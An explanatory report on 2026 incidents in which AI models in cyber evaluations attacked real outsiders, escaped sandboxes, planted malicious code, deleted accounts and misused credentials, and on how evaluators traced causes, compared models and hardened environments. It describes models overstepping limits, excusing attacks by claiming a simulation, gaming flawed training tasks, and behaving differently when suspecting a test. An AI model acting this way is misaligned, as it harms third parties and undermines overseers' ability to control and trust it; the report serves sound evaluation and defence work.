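They don't explain why the model never checked. In replays of key moments, it questioned ownership or authorisation in only 1.5% of cases. When Anthropic asked who had granted the permission, the model conceded every time that nobody had. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model had already downloaded every user's email address, read chat histories and deleted a user's account. Anthropic classes this behaviour as recklessness.

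### A model that usually did not stop

The internal research model had seemed the best behaved in July because it stopped its attack when it recognised a real company. Its target had shut down on schedule after 24 hours, and the model had searched for it. Unlike Mythos 5, it used about 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet it had found was real. It decided that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet and that the machines near its old target belonged to other contestants.

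Some of the evidence suggested that the system wasn't real, since a well-known public file store was missing and some replies arrived implausibly fast. But fresh instances of the model judged 66% of the evidence from this period to be signs of a real system, while the model had accepted only 31% during the run. In replays, it reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time. When questioned later, it always admitted at least some bias, which Mythos 5 was much less willing to do.

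The incident ended well, but the replays showed that the model rarely backed off quickly. When Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it had recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. If each stretch of ten actions were an independent chance to stop, the model would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred actions. If the chances were closely linked, a model that failed to stop early might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

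The model's belief about whether the situation was real did affect its behaviour. The model never backed off when Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictional one, and always did when Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. So the July account, that the model attacked by mistake and stopped when it learned the truth, is partly right. But it was lucky that the model stopped in the original run, and a single transcript could not have shown that. Google's defence of Gemini rests on three cases in which that model also stopped after identifying its targets.

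### Replications, and a model that is right about the replica

Anthropic then built simulations of the incidents so that it could compare models from the start of a task instead of from the middle of another model's transcript. An automated auditor simulated the environment. In the capture-the-flag scenario, the model could solve the task only by going outside the stated scope. Anthropic classed an action as severely harmful if it involved faking an identity, planting malicious code, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Another scenario gave the model ordinary programming tasks that it could finish only by probing or breaking out of a sandbox. The last scenario was a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face that included a message board.

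| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag task | Attempted sandbox escape | Attack on a simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
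| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic interprets these results as an improvement since Mythos 5. The newer models are clearly better on sandbox escapes, but in the capture-the-flag task, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did worse than the much older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They compare well mainly with Mythos 5, which was an outlier. Anthropic also describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to attempt an escape, which doesn't quite fit its own figures, because Sonnet 4.6 attempted escapes more often.

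The absolute rates are probably too high. The auditor actively tried to draw out bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often an impossible task with unclear authorisation comes up in ordinary use. Replaying the original transcripts also gave mixed results. Opus 5 always held back at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its package, but almost never at the point where the internal research model had begun to attack its neighbours.

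A more basic problem is that in every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly claimed that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 thought the whole environment was simulated in 76% of its harmful runs, and in the other 24% it thought the infrastructure was real but the people were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after calling the environment a simulation, which it was, so their harmful runs don't show that they would attack anything they thought was real.

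If a model would give the same poor reasons for thinking it was in a simulation on the real internet, then its correct conclusion in the replica is an accident. Mythos 5 had already reached that conclusion wrongly in the original incident. It is therefore useful to measure how a model concludes that it is in a simulation and whether it can tell a simulation from the real internet. A replica that is obviously fake, for instance because its messages read as machine-written, can't be used to measure this.

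### The second look at the AISI incident

On 23 October, Anthropic and AISI published separate analyses of the July incident in which Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a stranger's software project. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. AISI had reported ten affected runs out of 122 across all seven models, so the other six models had one affected run out of 79. The overall rate of 8% had obscured most of the difference between Mythos 5 and the other models, although some later runs had picked up what earlier ones left behind.

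Anthropic also replayed the most serious run from a fixed point. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, while three other models did so in 0 to 13%. All the models started from the same transcript, so AISI's poor instructions can't explain the difference.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's own study, is the closest thing so far to an outside check on the September diagnosis. In simulated replications of AISI's evaluation, Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting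 real people* reports that the model's faulty arguments always led to the conclusion that a target was simulated. If the model were merely confused, it should sometimes have mistaken a simulated target for a real one.

Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. A peculiarity of Anthropic's training is therefore less likely to be the whole cause.

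AISI's findings are more worrying than Anthropic's on one point. In Anthropic's September findings, a single unambiguous statement was enough to stop Mythos 5's original plan. But the Indian Express reports that AISI repeatedly edited the summary of the model's earlier actions to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the evaluation, and the attack rate did not fall. The placement may matter, since Anthropic's statement was in the latest tool output and AISI's was in a summary of past work. The scenarios also differed. Until someone tests the same statement in both places, Anthropic's result is weak support for the idea that Mythos 5 stops once it knows the truth.

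Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is a sensible default, because otherwise a model could avoid any adverse finding by writing that nothing was real. Evaluators still have to judge how good the model's grounds were for believing it was in a simulation.

#### Whether newer models are better or more suspicious

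Newer models did much better in later tests by Anthropic. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. In late November, Anthropic published results from a test called Siren, which gave models routine tasks and left useful resources just outside the permitted environment. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) gives misuse rates of 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models.

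However, Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and its public version expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. A model that suspects a test might behave better than it would otherwise, so the tests could overstate the improvement. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they noticed the evaluation.

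Mythos 5 behaved worse when it concluded that it was in a simulation, but evaluators fear that newer models behave better when they reach the same conclusion. When a test shows a low rate of misconduct, evaluators therefore also need to check whether the model thought the scenario was real.

### How a faulty training task can produce a misaligned model

Anthropic searched its training for the origin of biased reasoning and found no single root cause, but it did find several ways that faults in training environments could contribute. A training environment has a task, tools and a grader, like an evaluation, but its score is used to update the model. If a task is broken so that the honest solution fails and a trick succeeds, training rewards the model for using the trick.

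Some of Mythos 5's training tasks on simulated websites had a flaw that made the intended solution unavailable. The model then tried to finish by other means, including fabricating data, guessing large numbers of passwords and resetting other accounts' passwords. It sometimes justified this by noting that the website was only a simulation, and in one case it decided to use a colleague's credit card because it was in a sandbox anyway. Such episodes made up about 0.025% of its training. The websites were in fact simulated, but the model may have become too ready to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure, and to treat being in one as permission for such actions.

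The excuse became less common as Mythos 5's training went on, which counts against a simple version of this explanation, in which training rewarded the excuse and so should have made it more common. Milder kinds of biased reasoning, such as arguing that a forbidden shortcut was acceptable because the tests wouldn't check for it, appeared in roughly 2 to 3% of training episodes and did not increase either.

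The clearest experimental evidence comes from a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic deliberately trained in environments that encourage reward hacking. This version attacked in 38% of runs of the simplified Hugging Face scenario, while none of the ordinary models did. Anthropic connects the result with its earlier study *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, which found that reward hacking learned in flawed environments can generalise to serious misalignment. Learning to cheat a grader can thus make a model more likely to break into a computer, even if nobody rewarded it for breaking in.

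This shows what such training can do, but not how much of it Mythos 5 received by accident. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason its models differ in how often they try to escape, but hasn't confirmed this. The suspicion fits what OpenAI found in its own training, where broken tasks had rewarded models for getting around obstacles and out-of-scope probing increased over time.

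#### A decision to leave something out

Anthropic also had training tasks meant to teach the opposite lesson. It made existing tasks impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early tasks of this kind and another without them. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the tasks made a model lazy. The version without them did only slightly worse on alignment tests, within the range Anthropic had seen between runs before, so Anthropic released it.

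Anthropic now thinks leaving the tasks out was a mistake. In a later experiment, it resumed training from a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's training, using a wider set of these environments. An AI grader scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The average was 5.2 at the checkpoint, 4.1 for the released Mythos 5 and 2.8 for the version with more alignment training.

Another difference was that the released version's training penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. This might have made the model less inclined to check whether a target was in scope, so the missing tasks may not explain the whole difference. Even so, this cause has firmer support than any other, because the comparison involves Mythos 5 itself.

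Environment faults can therefore cause misalignment as well as produce behaviour that only looks like it. Investigators who trace an incident to a broken test may still have to check whether the model learned the behaviour in a broken training environment.

### Outside reactions and the METR investigation

Some press coverage stayed close to the July explanation. The Next Web wrote that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out" and pointed to the misconfiguration. The models did find the connection open, but Anthropic had just described the configuration error as the proximate cause and the models' behaviour as a second failure that the error exposed.

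Ramy Rahman of the security company ArmorCode told SC Media that organisations should stop treating the model as their main security boundary, because a capable agent will eventually misunderstand its scope. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and the founder of ImmuniWeb, told the publication that the victims could file criminal complaints. In his view, the developer is legally exposed because a real organisation was attacked, and a better explanation of the model's behaviour would not remove that exposure.

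Most of the evidence for the revised diagnosis comes from Anthropic, which built the models, and Claude models did much of the grading. Anthropic published the full Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its reading of the most serious case. It also signed an agreement that gives METR access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend.

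METR's report on the incidents does not appear to have come out by December 2026. Two other METR publications are easy to mistake for it. On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a fairly lightweight assessment based solely on Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review. On 5 November, METR published an 11-week study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. This study is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

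## Whether an environment failure should be handled first as a red-team finding

Handling an environment failure first as a red-team finding means logging the fault, reproducing it, giving it a severity and an owner, fixing it and retesting before anyone judges whether the model is misaligned. Anthropic took about six weeks to replace its first explanation, and AISI published its alignment study almost three months after it stopped its runs. Neither could leave its test environments open that long, so both had to act on the fault before they understood the model's behavior.

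### Three views of what to do first

People who commented on the summer's incidents mostly discussed blame and said little about procedure, but their views imply doing the work in different orders.

Some commentators would look at the environment first. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments, argues that models can easily leave a poorly built sandbox and that OpenAI's incident would have gone very differently in a properly configured one. Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos says in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos* that such tests belong in an environment with no internet connection. In the same article, Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology attributes the breach to OpenAI "being maybe a little sloppy with their evals".

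Others treat the model's conduct as the main finding. Anthropic's standard is that a model should behave appropriately when other protections fail, so an agent has failed once it attacks what it should know is a stranger's computer, even if a firewall stops the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues tend toward the same view, since they would count bad behaviour against a model even if it called its surroundings simulated. Both groups would still close the leak and improve containment. They disagree with Coder's chief executive and Pilling about what the main finding is, which affects who investigates the incident and for how long.

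The remaining option is to run both inquiries at once from the same preserved evidence, and AISI came closest to this. In its first public account, AISI said it was analysing the incident from both cybersecurity and alignment perspectives, and auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour. Some staff worked on the sandboxes and monitoring while others studied the transcripts. Järviniemi and colleagues describe an agreement that let a few researchers at AISI and Anthropic read the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group used redacted versions. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

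### The case for starting with the fault

Evaluators can confirm many leaks in minutes, for instance by requesting an outside web page from inside the sandbox. They don't have to interpret a chain of thought, and the result doesn't depend on which model was running.

Deciding whether the open path is a fault can be harder than confirming that it exists. Irregular and its customers had not fully agreed on their procedures, and a source quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) said the internet access was there to give a realistic picture of the models' abilities. Even after confirming the connection, an engineer might not have known whether anyone had intended it. Evaluators therefore need a written statement of what the environment is supposed to allow.

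Confirming a repair also takes longer than confirming a fault. In a separate exercise, AISI prompted an agent to learn what it could about its surroundings from inside a sandbox. The agent worked out an employee's full name from a username in the container's network settings and identified AISI's cloud provider from hardware identifiers. AISI hardened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found more inventive ways to recover the same information. Agents also got through OpenAI's rebuilt package server within hours.

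A better reason to act quickly is that an open leak endangers outsiders for as long as runs continue. OpenAI traced an alert to its evaluation in June but let the run go on, and two weeks later its agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. After an alert, AISI stopped the evaluation and disabled internal access to its most capable models, long before it could say how far any model was to blame. That was sensible, because a model that attacks outsiders in one environment may be running in several others. Suspending its access is a precaution that doesn't require first deciding whether it is misaligned.

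The leak also makes inferences about the model unreliable. If the prompt was false or the target was down, the model's behavior may have an innocent explanation, which investigators can't rule out until they have fixed the problem and checked again. Runs can also contaminate each other, as happened at AISI when agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left on GitHub.

Sometimes the only finding is about the environment. SandboxEscapeBench told its agents to escape, so when they found unintended ways out, there was no misconduct to explain.

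### What can go wrong if the fault comes first

Repairing an environment can destroy the conditions investigators need to study the model. After its incident, AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there. The malicious code had to be removed, but afterward nobody could test another model on the same pages. For their later experiments, Järviniemi and colleagues used another program to simulate the tool outputs, based on the original transcripts.

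Such a replacement is imperfect. In 89% of its runs in AISI's larger simulated evaluation, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated. It was right, which makes its behaviour hard to compare with what it would do on the real internet, and Järviniemi and colleagues left the model out of their main analysis of the July incident. Records of what a model did on the real internet are therefore especially valuable, but they have to be complete. To restart Mythos 5 partway through its attack, AISI needed the full transcript, not just a list of commands, and the summarising process that the original harness had used.

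Labeling an incident a misconfiguration can also become an excuse not to examine the model, because the incident goes to the infrastructure team, where nobody has to do so. OpenAI stressed that its incident with Irregular involved no sophisticated sandbox escape or zero-day, but that doesn't explain why the model attacked.

The organisation that classifies a leak usually has an interest in the result. A developer loses less from a supplier's configuration error than from evidence that its own model is misaligned. Irregular accepted blame in the post-mortem covered by CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, but it did not treat the behaviour of its customers' models as notable. Coder's chief executive also stands to gain from the view that companies need better environments. These interests don't make the classifications wrong, but they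 are a reason to have one team classify the leak and give the evidence about the model to people with less at stake.

### Deciding what to do and deciding what it means

These objections apply much more to what evaluators conclude than to what they do first. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the day it began its search, and nothing it learned later suggests that this was a mistake. Its mistake was to publish, a week later, a judgement about why the models had acted as they did. AISI also contained its incident immediately, but it said in its first account that it could not yet be certain what the agent had believed, so it had much less to retract.

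Evaluators can log a leak as critical on the first day and leave the question of the model's conduct open for months, because most of the evidence needed for attribution doesn't exist yet. The order of handling depends on what is urgent and what someone can act on.

On that basis, an environment failure should usually be handled first as a red-team finding, provided that evaluators save the evidence before they repair anything and open the inquiry into the model at the same time, even if it finishes much later. This is close to AISI's approach. Its main drawback is cost, because someone has to keep a closed copy of the faulty environment working after everyone else has moved to the repaired one. A company like Irregular, which already works under time pressure, would need its customers to pay for that.

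### Same environment, different models

Investigators can separate the model's contribution from the environment's by holding the environment fixed and changing the model. If several models face the same leak and only one attacks outsiders, the leak can't explain the difference, although it may still have been necessary for the attack.

AISI's evaluation in July came close to such a comparison, because it gave seven models the same open internet access.

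| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The figure of nine runs comes from Anthropic, and it matches AISI's count of ten minus the single GPT-5.6 Sol run. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper that discusses the AISI incident, instead reports 17 actions in 43 runs for Mythos 5 and two actions in 35 runs for GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of the 17 actions belong to one long sequence, so counting affected runs is better than treating the paper's figures as rates of 40% and 6%.

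If the runs were independent, chance alone would be an unlikely explanation for the gap. Of ten runs drawn at random from the two models' 78, nine or more would belong to Mythos 5 only about 1.7% of the time. But some of these agents used what others had left behind, so the runs were not all independent. If four of the nine Mythos 5 runs went out of scope only for that reason, the comparison would be five runs against one, and a split at least that lopsided would arise by chance about 15% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol also reused another agent's access token, so its count may be too high as well.

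The environment also varied somewhat between runs, because AISI used two cyber ranges and misconfigured some of the prompts. A commenter on Schneier's blog post about the incident, citing AISI's technical report, says that agents on the harder range sometimes received the instructions for the easier one, which made the task look unsolvable. If Mythos 5 had more than its share of those runs, the misconfigured prompts explain part of the gap.

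Counting runs also hides how much the actions differed. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with six outside network providers, got past four CAPTCHA challenges, and put a malicious server on the public internet. It was trying to attack the exercise's target, and failed because the server used the wrong port. Four Mythos 5 runs also exposed attack tools to the internet through similar services, which is much less serious than deceiving a stranger into accepting malware. Only Mythos 5 engaged in the worst conduct, but some of its nine runs may have been no more serious than GPT-5.6 Sol's one.

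None of the other five models went out of scope, but this is weak evidence about any one of them because they averaged only about nine runs each. A model that went out of scope in a fifth of its runs would still have about a 13% chance of staying in scope for all nine.

#### A more even comparison

Järviniemi and colleagues later ran each of eight models through the same 100 simulated scenarios, two to five times per scenario. In each, the model had a security challenge with a specified target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. They measured how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and classified the reasons it gave in its chain of thought when it didn't.

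| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
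| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Mythos 5 again went much further than GPT-5.6 Sol, this time with no real accounts for later agents to find. Uneven prompts and reused accounts therefore probably do not fully explain the difference in July.

The last column matters as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code, but mostly because something blocked it, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might score much worse. Claude Opus 4.8's rate may also be too low, because it reached its context limit in 153 of its 200 runs.

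The newer Claude models' low rates are also hard to interpret because these models raised the possibility of an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs.

A comparison between models can also start from the middle of a real incident. Anthropic restarted nine models just before the harmful steps in three of its transcripts and measured how often each held back on the next turn. On Mythos 5's transcript, Mythos 5 held back only about 23% of the time, while most of the others held back more than half the time. Opus 4.7 likewise had the lowest rate of the nine on its own transcript, at about 17%. On the internal research model's transcript, that model, Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 were all close to zero.

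This pattern is partly a result of the method. Investigators pick a transcript because the model in it misbehaved, and restart just before it did, so they tend to test that model where it behaves worst. Another model might never have reached that point, or might have misbehaved at a different one. Comparing models from the start of a task avoids this bias, though the environment is then usually simulated.

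### Same model, different evidence

To find out what a particular model was responding to, investigators hold the model fixed and change the information it is given, because differences between models don't show this. Anthropic used this method when it resampled Mythos 5 with added signs that the internet was real.

Järviniemi and colleagues used a graded version of this test when they edited the summary of Mythos 5's work. They added up to 16 statements indicating that the project's maintainer was a real outsider, and ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no added statements to all 16. Separately, they asked the model about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

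With about four of the statements, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it still attacked in every run even with all 16. Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model continued in only three of 25 runs (12%), although with so few runs the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

An explicit ban stopped most of the attacks, but facts about the victim stopped none. This is partly evidence of a flaw in the environment, because AISI had given its agents no rules for using the internet, and a clear prohibition might have prevented much of what happened. It is stronger evidence of a problem with the model, which went ahead even when, by its own answers, the attack was out of scope.

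When asked, Mythos 5 often answered that the attack was not allowed, and it attacked anyway. This counts against a more lenient reading of the incident. After reading the prompt that AISI published, Schneier (2026) concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. But a model relying on a loophole should answer that the attack is allowed. Mythos 5 gave its answers after AISI had added information, so they don't settle what the model would have said in July.

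Tests of this kind need controls, because any edit may change a model's behaviour, regardless of its content. When Anthropic began the internal research model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, the model always backed off. It backed off 14% of the time with a neutral opening and 5.5% of the time with no added opening. The difference between those two rates may be chance, but without the neutral opening, Anthropic could not have separated the effect of the statement's content from the effect of adding any text.

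The starting text can also bias the result. The harness's summary of Mythos 5's work had described real people with words such as "persona" and "sim", so a model restarted from it would have read its own mistake as an established fact. Järviniemi and colleagues replaced those words with neutral ones, and Mythos 5 still attacked. The wording of the questions also affects the result. Six of seven models often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm a real person. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what models said and what they did was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

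### A worked triage

The sequence below combines AISI's containment steps, the usual handling of a red-team finding, and the two kinds of comparison above. No organisation appears to prescribe it. The case and its numbers are invented.

A company is testing a model on a capture-the-flag task set in a fictional shipping firm. The prompt says there is no internet access. The sandbox can contact one package server, which is misconfigured and forwards requests to any address. The firewall logs show traffic to an outside machine during run 41 of 60. The agent had found its target unresponsive, reached the internet through the package server, and used a default password to read customer records at a real freight company.

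The evaluators begin by containing the leak. They stop every run that uses the package server, because all have the same way out, and block the server's outgoing traffic at a separate firewall. They warn the freight company so it can change its password. Until they know more, they suspend the model's access to live systems elsewhere in their own company. They pause the machines involved but don't delete or rebuild them.

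Before repairing anything, they save the machines' disks and memory, the package server's settings, the firewall logs, the prompts, the complete transcript with its reasoning and any summaries, and the exact version of the model. They record whatever the agent left on outside websites before asking the owners to remove it. They give a copy of these records, with the freight company's customer data removed, to someone who did not help build the exercise.

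An engineer then reproduces the fault without the model. She starts a copy of the snapshot in a closed network, with a dummy server in place of the internet, and sends the same request the agent sent. The package server forwards it every time, which proves the leak without relying on anything the agent wrote. She also finds that the target failed to start in nine of the runs. The evaluators log the forwarding fault and the failed startups as separate findings and give each an owner. Once the owners have fixed them, a tester looks for other ways out of the sandbox, because blocking one request is little evidence that others are blocked.

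The evaluators retest the model in the corrected environment, which has a working target, an accurate prompt and no route to the real internet. This alone would show little, because a model that can't reach outsiders can't attack them. The evaluators therefore add a simulated internet that includes a simulated freight company. They restore the original faults in this simulation, then change one thing at a time and run each version 40 times.

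| Version of the test | Runs in which the model attacked the freight company |
|---|---|
| All the original faults | 14 of 40 |
| The same, but the target works | 1 of 40 |
| The same as the first, plus a rule naming the permitted systems | 5 of 40 |
| The same as the first, plus clear signs that the company is real | 13 of 40 |
| All the original faults, with a different model | 2 of 40 |

The evaluators attribute the event only at this point. The leak was entirely a fault in the environment, and the dead target explains most of the pressure on the model to look elsewhere. A clear rule would have prevented many of the attacks. But signs that the company was real made almost no difference, so an honest mistake about the company doesn't explain the model's conduct. A different model in the same position also rarely attacked. The evaluators close the two environment findings and open a third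 against the model, for attacking outsiders when it can't reach its target. Because the freight company was simulated in the retest, they also note how often the model said so.

If the signs of reality had reduced the number of runs with attacks from 14 to one, and the second model had attacked as often as the first, the evaluators would have had good reason to attribute most of the event to the environment.

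## How evaluation environments have been tested and hardened since August 2026

In the shipping example, an engineer proved with a single request that the leak existed, but only after an agent had used it. Much of the hardening since August 2026 consists of sending such requests before the run and limiting the damage from any leaks those requests don't reveal.

Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration, when it needed several. It had spent the spring hardening its own systems, for example by setting its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It said this work had missed evaluations, especially those that outside companies ran. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live, but usually only had software review a sample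 of the transcripts afterwards.

### Why watching models rarely finds a leak

Evaluators could skip testing the environment and rely on transcripts to reveal any leak. If a model visibly uses an open route in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all show nothing is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing the leak at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Irregular says its incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. The table's figures use p = exactly 1 in 10,000 and hold only if reviewers recognise the leak whenever they read a transcript that contains it.

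| Runs | Chance of seeing the leak if reviewers read every transcript | If they read one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 26% |

Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed in July ended in a break-in. At that rate, evaluators would have to read about 70,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of finding a break-in. A short record without incidents is weak evidence that an environment is secure, since 300 clean runs rule out only incident rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence.

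In practice, p can also rise sharply when the target fails. Irregular's incidents usually happened hundreds of turns into a run, so a trial that stops after 50 turns would miss most of them. A long record with one model doesn't apply to the next, which may search harder.

Evaluators also learn nothing from runs that nobody reviews. The office of Rep. Casar, of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the July incidents. Even successful monitoring catches outward leaks late, because the run that reveals one is often the run in which the agent attacks somebody's computer.

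A direct connection test, such as requesting an outside web page from inside the sandbox, avoids most of these problems. One attempt is enough to detect a route that is always open, so the test would have found the fault in Irregular's environments before the first run.

However, the test only finds routes it tries. In OpenAI's ExploitGym environment, a direct request to an outside website would presumably have failed, and the evaluators would have concluded that the sandbox was closed. The agents got out through the package server, a route that a tester could only have discovered by attacking the server or asking what it was connected to.

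### Before the run

On 16 October, three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and advises them to assume, when designing their controls, that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities.

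#### Routes out of the sandbox

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to run cyber evaluations without internet access by default. The only outside connection should be to the model's API, the interface through which programs send requests to the model. The organisations should verify this configuration before every evaluation, because a setting that was right for one customer may be wrong for the next.

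A thorough check involves more than trying to load a web page. Programs can also send data through name lookups or connect to a numerical address, and a firewall may block one and allow the other. The check should also include attempts to bypass each proxy, a server that passes on requests for the sandbox. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports that AISI added a proxy to hide its internal addresses from OpenClaw, the agent that had worked out an employee's name. The agent bypassed the proxy, connected directly to external services and identified AISI from their security certificates.

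Where an evaluation needs some network access, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a strict allowlist and a monitored gateway. For each service on the list, testers should ask where an agent could go if it took control of the service, which was the weak point in OpenAI's set-up, and what information the service gives out in normal use. In AISI's experiment, a single request to a permitted service returned the names of more than a thousand models that AISI had fine-tuned (trained further for particular purposes). The agent used these names to reconstruct an accurate chronology of AISI's research themes. A vulnerability scan would have found nothing wrong, because the service was working as designed.

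#### Asking the model to escape

Connection tests can't find an unknown flaw in permitted software, so Anthropic also wants partners to red-team the sandbox with the model they are about to test. The model analyses the sandbox's configuration, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People should supervise it closely, and the sandbox should have no internet access and ideally sit inside a second sandbox. Anthropic uses pre-release models this way to test its own virtualisation stack, the software that runs its virtual machines.

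Testing with a model that is trying to escape takes far fewer runs than waiting for a leak to appear. If such a model finds a certain flaw in one attempt out of 20, then 60 attempts have about a 95% chance of revealing it, whereas the example above needed 30,000 runs. Anthropic similarly recommends long rehearsals, because an evaluation may run thousands of times and each run gives the agent another chance to find a flaw.

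A model's failure to escape is still weak evidence that a sandbox is secure. The model may have refused to try hard, and AISI warns that an agent that knows it is under evaluation could deliberately underperform. Human testers and tests built around known sandbox flaws, such as SandboxEscapeBench, can partly make up for this. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend red-teaming the controls with both people and AI systems, but using AI only where an out-of-scope action couldn't harm critical systems.

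After the rehearsal, evaluators should discard the machines the model used, because material left on them can help later agents, as happened on OpenAI's package server. The agencies recommend using single-use infrastructure where possible and limiting communication between agents.

Irregular says it is setting up a dedicated internal team to challenge its assumptions about security, containment and control of the models. That sounds like ongoing red-teaming of its evaluation environments, but Irregular hasn't described the team's methods or results. CyberScoop noted that Irregular gave few details of how it had fixed the original faults.

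#### Credentials and answers

Partners should keep the model's API keys outside the environment, which they can do with a proxy that adds the real key after a request leaves the sandbox. AISI's OpenClaw sandbox used a similar setup, so the agent saw only dummy keys. If the evaluation software keeps the model outside the sandbox, as AISI's Inspect does, the sandbox may not need a connection to the model at all. Removing live credentials limits what an escaped agent can do with the evaluator's own accounts, but not what it can do with passwords it finds elsewhere. The credentials that OpenAI's agents first used against Hugging Face came from a public dataset.

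Anthropic's rules for partners don't cover answers or scoring code, and the changes since August mostly concern outward leaks. For inward leaks, evaluators still depend on older measures, such as removing a project's later history and limiting web access. They can also test for inward leaks directly by running a script before the evaluation that searches every file the agent can read for the flag and the scoring program. Such a search would probably have found the flag that CAISI accidentally left in a configuration file, but it would miss a compressed or encoded answer. Running the scoring program outside the sandbox, after the agent has stopped, prevents the agent from reading or altering it.

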